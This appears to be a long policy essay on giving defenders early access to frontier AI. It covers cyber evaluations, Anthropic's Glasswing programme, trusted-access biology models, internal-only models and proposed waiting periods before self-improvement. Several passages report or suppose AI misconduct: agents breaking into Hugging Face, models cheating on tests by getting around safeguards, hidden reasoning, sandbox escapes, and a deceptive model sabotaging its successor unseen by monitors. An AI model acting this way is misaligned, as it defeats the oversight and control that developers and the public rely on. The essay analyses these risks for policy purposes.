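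On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was further behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, with 32 steps and about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how these models would do against a well-guarded company.

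Defenders need much of this time to install patches. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline linked from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Patches also take time to write. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of two weeks for serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted to defenders in April 2026.

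The table combines these figures with an assumption that finding and reporting a flaw takes one month. In the last row, the volunteers who maintain the software have a three-month backlog to clear before they can start on the flaw.

| Software | Find, report and wait | Write the patch | Install it | Total | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own online service | 1 month | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 months to spare | 5.5 to spare |
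| Software that customers must update | 1 month | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 late | 2.5 to spare |
| A volunteer project with a backlog | 4 months | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 3.5 late | 0.5 late |

The same head start can be ample for a company that runs its own code and useless for a volunteer project. Releasing a patch also creates a dangerous period, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what the patch fixed, and strong models make this quicker. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then easier to attack than before its release.

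Faster AI progress could shrink the gap between closed and open-weight models, which is now four to seven months. If both kinds of developers moved twice as fast, the gap would fall to between two and three and a half months, and installing patches alone takes three months. At ten times the pace, it would be 12 to 21 days, about as long as it takes to write one patch. Open-weight developers might instead stay four to seven months behind. Defenders would then have as long as they do now to repair the flaws that one model can find, but several stronger models would arrive before they finished.

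AISI doesn't predict that open models will match Mythos Preview on this schedule. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen came in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and open-weight developers may need longer to reproduce them. A later test by British and American government institutes supports this caution. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

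A rival closed model can catch up much sooner. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, after Mythos Preview. Both results date from April. Anthropic's restrictions could protect people from attacks using this level of ability only if OpenAI's safeguards also held.

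### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the first partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* reports that Anthropic also committed $100 million in usage credits and that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

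By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It said this was partly because most of the standard 90-day disclosure period still lay ahead, but it also described overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked it to send reports more slowly.

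On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have comparable models within six to twelve months. It adds that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as had access at the time.

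Between September and November, repairs to the open-source projects almost stopped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has found. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has criticised Glasswing since the spring.

| Anthropic's record | 8 September | 2 November |
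|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings with a public entry | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Anthropic had marked about 4% of the public entries as fixed, not counting duplicates and withdrawn findings. The true number of fixes is probably higher. The record appears to cover only the open-source scan, so it would leave out flaws that Mozilla or Microsoft fixed in their own code. Garrity counts 442 published vulnerabilities that he can credit to Anthropic, about twice the number listed as fixed in the record. He also thinks other people find and fix some flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, which would explain many of the duplicates.

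Still, possible vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are checked. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it had found more than 29,000, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, up from 1,129 in May, to maintainers who asked for them and had to do the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, rejected 19 of 34 such reports and classed six as minor, with nine still to assess. Stronger models could lengthen the queue, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding flaws.

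If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. The volunteers would have been far from ready. Attackers had exploited only two of Garrity's 442 vulnerabilities, but that could mean defenders acted in time, most of the flaws weren't useful to attackers, or few attackers had good enough tools yet.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim of a large jump in ability, but they measure performance in simulated attacks, not the value of the 37,966 findings.

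Anthropic's results also suggest that exclusive access to the strongest model matters less than being able to fix what it finds. Anthropic sells businesses a security tool called Claude Security. Within three weeks of its launch, customers had used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

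### From GPT-Rosalind to GPT-6 Astra

On 16 April, nine days after Glasswing began, OpenAI applied trusted access to biology with GPT-Rosalind. According to a TIME report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, the model is much better at chemistry, biology and experimental design than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI offered it only to vetted organisations with strict internal controls, at least at first. A spokesperson said this let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk. GPT-Rosalind is a poor test of the adaptation buffer, because those customers wanted it for research and TIME reported no programme to repair a particular weakness before the capability spread.

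Anthropic later moved towards a public release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing started. Anthropic designed Fable 5 for general use. Mythos 5, which is for security professionals, uses the same underlying model with some of Fable 5's safeguards lifted.

Three days later the US government, citing national security, used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again two weeks later. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 around the beginning of July, after Anthropic had added safeguards, but on 8 July Mythos 5 was still limited to trusted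 American organisations.

The order was supposed to keep the models from foreigners, but it also kept Mythos 5 from American defenders for two weeks. If the defenders had a four-month lead over open models, they lost about an eighth of it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with the authorities but did not publish. The administration approved a wide release after further tests and meetings, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026), and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. The 13-day preview gave officials time to test the model, but the serious flaws Anthropic found in its scan of open-source software took an average of 14 days to patch. OpenAI did not report what its partners had repaired.

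Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to make such arrangements more regular. Under the order, developers can choose to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. During that time, officials can study a model while most defenders still wait for access.

A review before release may shorten defenders' head start, depending on how open-weight developers catch up. If they learn mainly by using the released model, delaying the release delays them too. If they would make the same progress without it, a full 30-day review uses up a quarter of a four-month lead. Officials could make up for some of the lost time by sharing any flaws they find.

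On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to loosen the limits for more defenders over time.

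This arrangement lets people use Astra for medicine or mathematics while defenders work on software. But it relies on the public version refusing restricted requests, and Anthropic has warned that making any model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around its safeguards, is "probably impossible". If a jailbreak works, attackers get the restricted ability on the day of the public release, and defenders lose their head start. A company can also lose control of a model it hasn't released publicly. TIME reported that some unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos Preview.

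### Who picks the customers

Trusted access gives someone the power to decide who counts as a defender. When the government limited access to GPT-5.6, Sam Altman said extensive testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves been picking customers since April. Axios described them as kingmakers, because access to their best models had become a competitive advantage for security companies.

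Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told TIME that companies should not make such decisions. He compared them to decisions about how much pollution to allow in drinking water, which the government makes. But Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

Companies may also choose badly because they lack information. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that companies can't see classified intelligence about likely attacks. It also notes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved in Glasswing than large technology firms. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes giving full-strength tools to qualified defenders at American agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors. Use of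 the tools would be logged and audited, and other defenders could be added quickly during a major incident.

Large firms are a reasonable place to start, since a repair to Windows or Chrome also protects people outside Glasswing. But many hospitals and water utilities also run old systems that only they can update. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon (2026) call these operators trailing-edge organisations and doubt that access to a model would help them much by itself, because they lack staff who could supervise the tools and check that a repair doesn't interrupt a vital service. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want the government to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. They cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

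In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, a security executive at Aisle, argues that restricting access to these models can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. A water utility without early access has to wait for the public release, when attackers get the model too. The restriction helps the utility only if its suppliers fix their products in the meantime.

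Users abroad have the weakest claim on the people who choose who gets access. The June order singled out foreign nationals, and GPT-5.6 went first to partners inside the United States. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, calls this process opaque and undemocratic, and thinks it will tear the Western AI industry apart while Chinese developers catch up. He also predicted that the public would lose normal access to the best models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public less than two weeks later, but his complaint about the lack of settled rules still applied.

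Leaving foreigners out also weakens the defence, because much of the world's essential digital infrastructure is outside the United States. An American bank may depend on a foreign supplier's code. Stephanie Batalis of CSET told TIME that it is harder to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. A cautious company may therefore turn away foreign scientists it has no reason to distrust. According to Khaleej Times, Chinese officials feared that the United States might use Mythos against China, and discussed restricting foreign access to China's own best models. If both countries restricted foreign access, defenders in each would lose access to tools made in the other.

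### Why biology is harder to defend

In computer security, AI can speed up defence as well as attack. A program can look for a flaw, write a patch and test it entirely in software, and the patch can reach a million machines as easily as one. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cyberspace. They also note that human organisations may slow the defenders, which is consistent with Glasswing's backlog.

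Even if AI sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, defenders would still be slower. A virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient.

Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people, and the total doubles every ten days. If designing a vaccine takes one month, and making and giving it takes three more, about 410,000 people will have caught the virus by then. If AI cuts the design time to one day, about 55,000 will have caught it. The outbreak still grows more than 500-fold during the three months of physical work.

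Early access also helps biological defenders less than it helps security teams. A security team can run Mythos on a program and fix the flaws it finds, and an attacker with the same model will probably find many of the same ones. Biologists with GPT-Rosalind can't find and fix human vulnerabilities in the same way, because there are many possible pathogens and nobody can prepare a vaccine against each one.

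The better preparations are general ones. Toner, who says she isn't an expert, suggests examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing drugs or vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. None of these requires access to the newest model, so governments could start well before a dangerous model exists. But building factories, filling stockpiles and making new rules can take years, and TIME calculated from past trends that an open model comparable to GPT-Rosalind could appear by the end of 2026.

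Attackers also face physical obstacles. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, told TIME that biological research takes more steps and more time than a cyberattack. It is therefore less clear that releasing a model like GPT-Rosalind would lead to harm. One obstacle is getting the DNA, so screening orders can stop an attack before it begins.

The evidence about biological risk is also poorer than the evidence about cyber risk. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a computer system, but they can't safely measure whether it helps someone start an epidemic. As Batalis told TIME, people know that cyberattacks happen regularly, but have no comparable record of biological attacks. A government may therefore notice late that the buffer has begun, or spend years restricting a model that was never very dangerous.

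### Takeoffs of months and of days

The 2026 releases suggest that giving defenders access first could do some good in a takeoff of several months. Six weeks after Glasswing began, companies with good engineers and control of their own code had found thousands of serious flaws and repaired many of them. In a six-month takeoff, they would have had more than four months left. Other defenders would have had much less time. Anthropic took eight weeks, almost a third of a six-month takeoff, to extend access beyond the first 50 or so organisations, and most open-source repairs were still unfinished after seven months.

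Most of these delays arose because people had to check reports, write patches or agree on who should have access. Governments and companies can shorten them beforehand by paying maintainers, vetting defenders in many countries and settling the rules for a restricted release. A company that has to negotiate all this after it has built the model will use up much of its lead.

Even so, a real takeoff lasting months would probably be harder to manage than 2026 was. Maintainers already couldn't handle Mythos-level abilities, although AI was improving much more slowly than it would in an intelligence explosion. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

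Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether giving defenders access first would work in a takeoff lasting days. Patches took two weeks on average, so people working at that speed would not finish one round of repairs. AI might be much faster if it checked, wrote and installed every patch itself, but no one has tried this across the software that society depends on. Installing patches that quickly would also be risky, because a faulty update can do widespread damage, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024 when it disrupted airports around the world. In a takeoff of days, people would have to let an AI they barely understood change almost every important system at once, with no time to check its work.

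The main danger in such a takeoff would also be different, because it would come from the leading developer losing control of its own system. An adaptation buffer gives no protection against that. It protects people against those who are months behind the leading developer, and they would still be behind after a few days.

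## Models kept inside the company, and proposals to tie their use to public release

The leading developer can lose control of a model that the public has never used, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can also automate its AI research with such a model, so most of a takeoff could happen before outsiders see any of it. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argued against training AGI in secret, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that a company could start an intelligence explosion without outsiders noticing. By the end of 2026, the leading companies were themselves proposing limits.

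### How steady progress can look like a jump

In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, AI software doubles in quality nine times in the 17 months after full automation. If the developer released a model after every doubling, the public would see nine steps, with four and a half months to get used to the first but only about two weeks between steps by the end. If it released nothing until the 17 months were over, the public would see a single improvement of about 500-fold. The research progress would be equally smooth in both cases, but outsiders would experience a hard takeoff in the second.

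The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects companies to drift towards the second case. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model will take more and more of developers' resources while benefiting them less. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for work that its own researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos. This work takes staff and computing power away from AI research.

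Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI is probably only a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If every release then threatens another group of workers, companies may fear government intervention. They can avoid attention by using their best models only for research. Patel also expects companies to earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of what they have now.

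For now, though, companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. The company listed its shares in November, so it has public shareholders who expect that growth to continue. Patel's forecast better fits a later stage, when a developer has enough money or investors to carry on without new products.

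A model can also stay inside a company for ordinary reasons. In March 2026, someone found draft announcements of Claude Mythos that Anthropic had exposed by mistake. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that, according to the drafts, Anthropic planned a slow release because the model was very good at cyberattacks and very expensive to run. Anthropic was already testing it with selected customers. The public got Fable 5 about ten weeks later.

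### What outsiders know about the internal models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' best internal models were safe to release. The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. According to *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), some of them wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether the companies should train new ones.

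The employees' first concern was reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting around their own safeguards. The employees' second concern was hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too …* reports that sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

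Neither company disputed this in its published reply. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Still, the sources were anonymous, and neither company published the tests the sources described. Two dozen people are a small share of the companies' thousands of employees, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The report is good evidence of a serious internal dispute and weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are.

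Some evidence of what unreleased models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Parekh notes that mathematicians were still debating what it had achieved.

A leaked investor letter gives estimates of how much Anthropic uses its own models. As Patel reports, the letter puts Anthropic's share of all Claude usage at roughly a third, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Even if customers' use had stayed flat, Anthropic's would have had to grow at least 4.5-fold to reach that share. In *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), LessWrong user AdamYedidia quotes Patel's account at length and reproduces another estimate from the letter, that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

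The letter came from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* reports that Anthropic is one of the fund's largest bets and that Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* says the Wall Street Journal reviewed the letter. That review is evidence that the letter is authentic, but not that its estimates are right. Aschenbrenner could be unusually well informed, but he also profits if investors believe that Anthropic is accelerating.

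Anthropic's filing with the American financial regulator is better evidence. Rai reports that Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. By this measure, internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and since April its monthly value had exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding shares given to employees. A switch to more expensive models may explain some of this growth, but only a small part. Mythos Preview, for example, cost about three times as much per token as Anthropic's later Fable 5.2. The filing doesn't confirm the letter's estimate of one third, because this part of it doesn't include how much customers used.

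Anthropic's researchers can also give a model far more work than an ordinary subscriber can. Parekh describes a research run that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He estimates that someone using a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million from a top model in that time.

Heavy use doesn't prove rapid progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI does worse on real research work than on tests. It finds that the longest tasks OpenAI's AI completed with 80% reliability grew in length much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Anthropic had not published equally detailed data. If its models show the same pattern, the gap between internal and public models may be wide without a takeoff having begun.

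### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. He still opposes pausing AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

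Under the speed limit, a company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the feedback loop from running out of control and give people time to study each model.

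Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use the model for research on making AI more capable, though it can still use it for safety research.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes several other steps. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not going well enough by January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal deployment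 of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, releases will resume once Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

Once the 14-day waiting period ends, Anthropic's researchers may use a new model to work on its successor, while the release pause still keeps the public from using it. If this continues, the public will fall further behind the company, even though both measures are supposed to make AI safer.

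Developers could also use the wording to avoid the wait. If "significantly greater" meant five points on the Epoch index, a developer could improve its model four points at a time and never have to wait. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait. The exemption for safety research is harder to define. For instance, when OpenAI trained its long-horizon model to remember instructions better, the model became both safer and more useful for research.

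### How much time a wait adds

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing the ability to stop its AI. If the company makes no progress while it waits, a wait of 14 days per generation adds up to 84 days. By the same calculation, a legally required wait of 90 days per generation would add up to 540 days, or about a year and a half.

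But developers would not stop work during the wait, because they could continue with the previous model. Suppose that the old model makes research twice as fast as people alone and the new one makes it three times as fast. In 90 days with the old model, the developer does as much research as people alone would do in 180. The new model would have done it in 60 days, so the wait costs 30 days and not 90. In general, if the new model is g times as useful for research as the old one, a wait of W days costs

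W × (1 − 1/g) days.

The table gives the total over six generations.

| Wait per generation | Research stops during the wait | New model three times as useful (g = 3) | New model 1.5 times as useful (g = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 56 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 240 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 360 days | 180 days |

Under the formula, a wait also delays progress more when models improve faster. If each model were ten times as useful as the last, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 81 days. A legal wait would therefore slow a hard takeoff much more than it would slow today's progress, provided that companies obeyed it when they had most to gain from breaking it.

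Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has run more detailed simulations. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. His median estimates are below.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
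|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are very uncertain. But the figure for full automation is much smaller than Häggström's method would suggest, partly because it covers only the early part of a takeoff, when each new model speeds up research only modestly. Two extra months would be enough to write a patch for a serious software flaw, but most organisations would still be installing it when the two months ended.

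Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, a run that starts six weeks later can be about 24% more efficient, so the delayed model will probably be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work, since rules about how a developer may use its model don't bind a thief who steals the weights.

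### Patel's amendment

Under Amodei's rule, a company could keep a new model secret for 90 days and then use it to help build its successor. On 2 December Patel proposed closing this gap by requiring developers to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor.

Before companies release a model, he wants them to make sure it is honest and helpful and to build safeguards against users who want help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example from 2026, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the safeguarded version, were also available to the public.

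Patel expects four benefits: developers would learn how to align their models better, the public and governments would see what AI can do, no company could gain extreme power in secret, and developers would race less. The rule would have to cover the whole industry, because a company that followed it alone would fall behind.

The main difference from Amodei's version is when the 90 days begin. If a company took three months to prepare a model for release, the low end of Kokotajlo's estimate, it could not use the model for research until about 180 days after training, instead of 90. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 1,080 days, or almost three years, though the delay to research would again be shorter if it continued with older models.

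The amendment would also give companies a new reason to release models. At present, preparing a release slows down a company's research, so the company may be tempted to skip the release. With the amendment, it could not use a new model for research until it had done that work, so it would want to finish quickly. Leaving out minor features, such as tools for making slides, would be a good way to save time, but rushing the tests of its safeguards would be dangerous, so a government that adopted the rule would probably need a minimum safety standard as well.

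A law would also have to define public release. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that one option under consideration is to offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would bring in some useful outside testers, but ordinary people would not see what the model could do. A company might also set a price that almost nobody could pay. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, the 36-hour research run that Parekh describes would have cost about $3,900.

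The amendment would restrict only research on the next model. A company could still use an unreleased system for other purposes, including planning a coup with fewer human helpers. The amendment would limit how far the company could get ahead by having its models improve themselves, but the company would always have at least one model that nobody else could use.

### Misuse and loss of control

Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. He compares a company that thinks otherwise to an owner who considers a pit bull too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. He asks how the company's monitors could catch a group of AI agents secretly tampering with the next model's training if they can't reliably catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon. In his view, before a company lets a model build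 its successor, it must solve all the problems it would have to solve before a release, and others too.

The comparison works well for the faults that Axios' sources described. A model that deceives the people who monitor it is dangerous in any setting, and more so where it can alter future models. AdamYedidia found this part of the argument very convincing and became much more favourable to releasing powerful models.

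It works less well when the danger comes from the users. A model that follows instructions perfectly and can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous if anyone can use it, but the company's own researchers have no reason to ask for that explanation. Suppose one person in ten million wants to cause a catastrophe and can get around a model's safeguards. A service with 500 million users would have about 50 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would very probably have none. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely for this kind of reason.

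A model might refuse every dangerous request from the public and still sabotage its successor. Preparing a model for release therefore requires partly different safeguards from preparing it for AI research, and a model that is ready for one may not be ready for the other.

Patel could reply that companies can build safeguards against malicious users, and should do so before using a powerful model for research. But Anthropic has said that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If regulators required full resistance for a model that could help start an epidemic, they could probably never approve its release, and the company could then never use it to build a successor. People who want AI development to stop might welcome that. A government that wanted development to continue would have to decide how much risk of misuse to accept in return for public scrutiny.

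### What a quiet release can show

AdamYedidia doubts that 90 days of public use without trouble would be much evidence that a model is safe for research. The public would mostly give it different tasks from those of an automated researcher with access to training data and thousands of other agents. If the public version also refuses to do advanced AI research, the release would not test the model on the work that the rule is about.

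A deceptive model would be especially hard to detect because it might behave well in ordinary conversations with users, where it has little to gain from misbehaving, then act differently when it can influence its successor.

A small calculation shows how little a quiet release might prove. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage AI research, and that public use would reveal a sign of this in 30% of such cases. Suppose also that a safe model never gives a false alarm. If 90 days pass without trouble, the chance that the model is a saboteur falls only from 20% to about 15%:

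(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15.

If public use would reveal the problem 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%. The value of the evidence depends on how often public use reveals that a model is dangerous, which nobody knows.

A release can be useful even if it doesn't show that a model is safe. If users find serious deception, the company has a strong reason to keep the model away from research, and it can't easily hide the problem. Outside scientists can run their own tests instead of relying on unnamed employees, and politicians can see for themselves how capable the models have become. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for the worried employees to speak directly to the public, according to IBTimes UK. If the model were public, people would depend less on what insiders were willing to tell them.

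Some of these benefits don't require a release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. A company could report these figures every month, even for a model it considered too dangerous to release. But it would be reporting on itself, and the figures would not reveal an unexpected fault as millions of users might. Kokotajlo proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, which would provide far more testers than a company normally has while exposing the model to far fewer potential criminals than a public service would.

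### Whether release helps rivals

Releasing a model lets competitors distil it by training their own on its answers. Patel proposes that public models refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for self-improvement while American companies are waiting. But the refusals would not prevent distillation, because a rival can learn a great deal from a model's answers about programming or mathematics.

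The safeguards would also have to withstand jailbreaks. If a foreign developer got around them on the day of release, it could use the American model for AI research 90 days before the company that built it was allowed to. The amendment would then give an advantage to the competitor least willing to follow the rules. American companies could limit the damage by watching for such use and closing accounts, since the model would stay on their servers.

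How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If waits slowed American companies by two months, a lead of six to twelve months over China would shrink by between a sixth and a third, assuming Chinese developers kept to their own schedule. The loss would be smaller if those developers depend heavily on copying American models, because they would also have to wait longer for new models to copy.

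A smaller lead could be dangerous even if no one is racing towards superintelligence. In *AI #197* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI will gain abilities nobody anticipated, some with potentially terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models do not have a large lead. He was commenting on advances in breaking encryption, as governments and companies urged a rapid move to stronger methods. In such a case, compulsory release could give attackers a tool that defenders needed to have first.

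### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned superintelligence if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own capabilities improve. Separately, developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

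These limits concern how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period concerns how quickly developers use each model to make AI more capable. A wait only delays the point when people can no longer follow what AI does. A limit that held would prevent that, so people could keep benefiting from access indefinitely. But OpenAI's statement gives no date or number for any limit and doesn't require companies to release a model at any stage.

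To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

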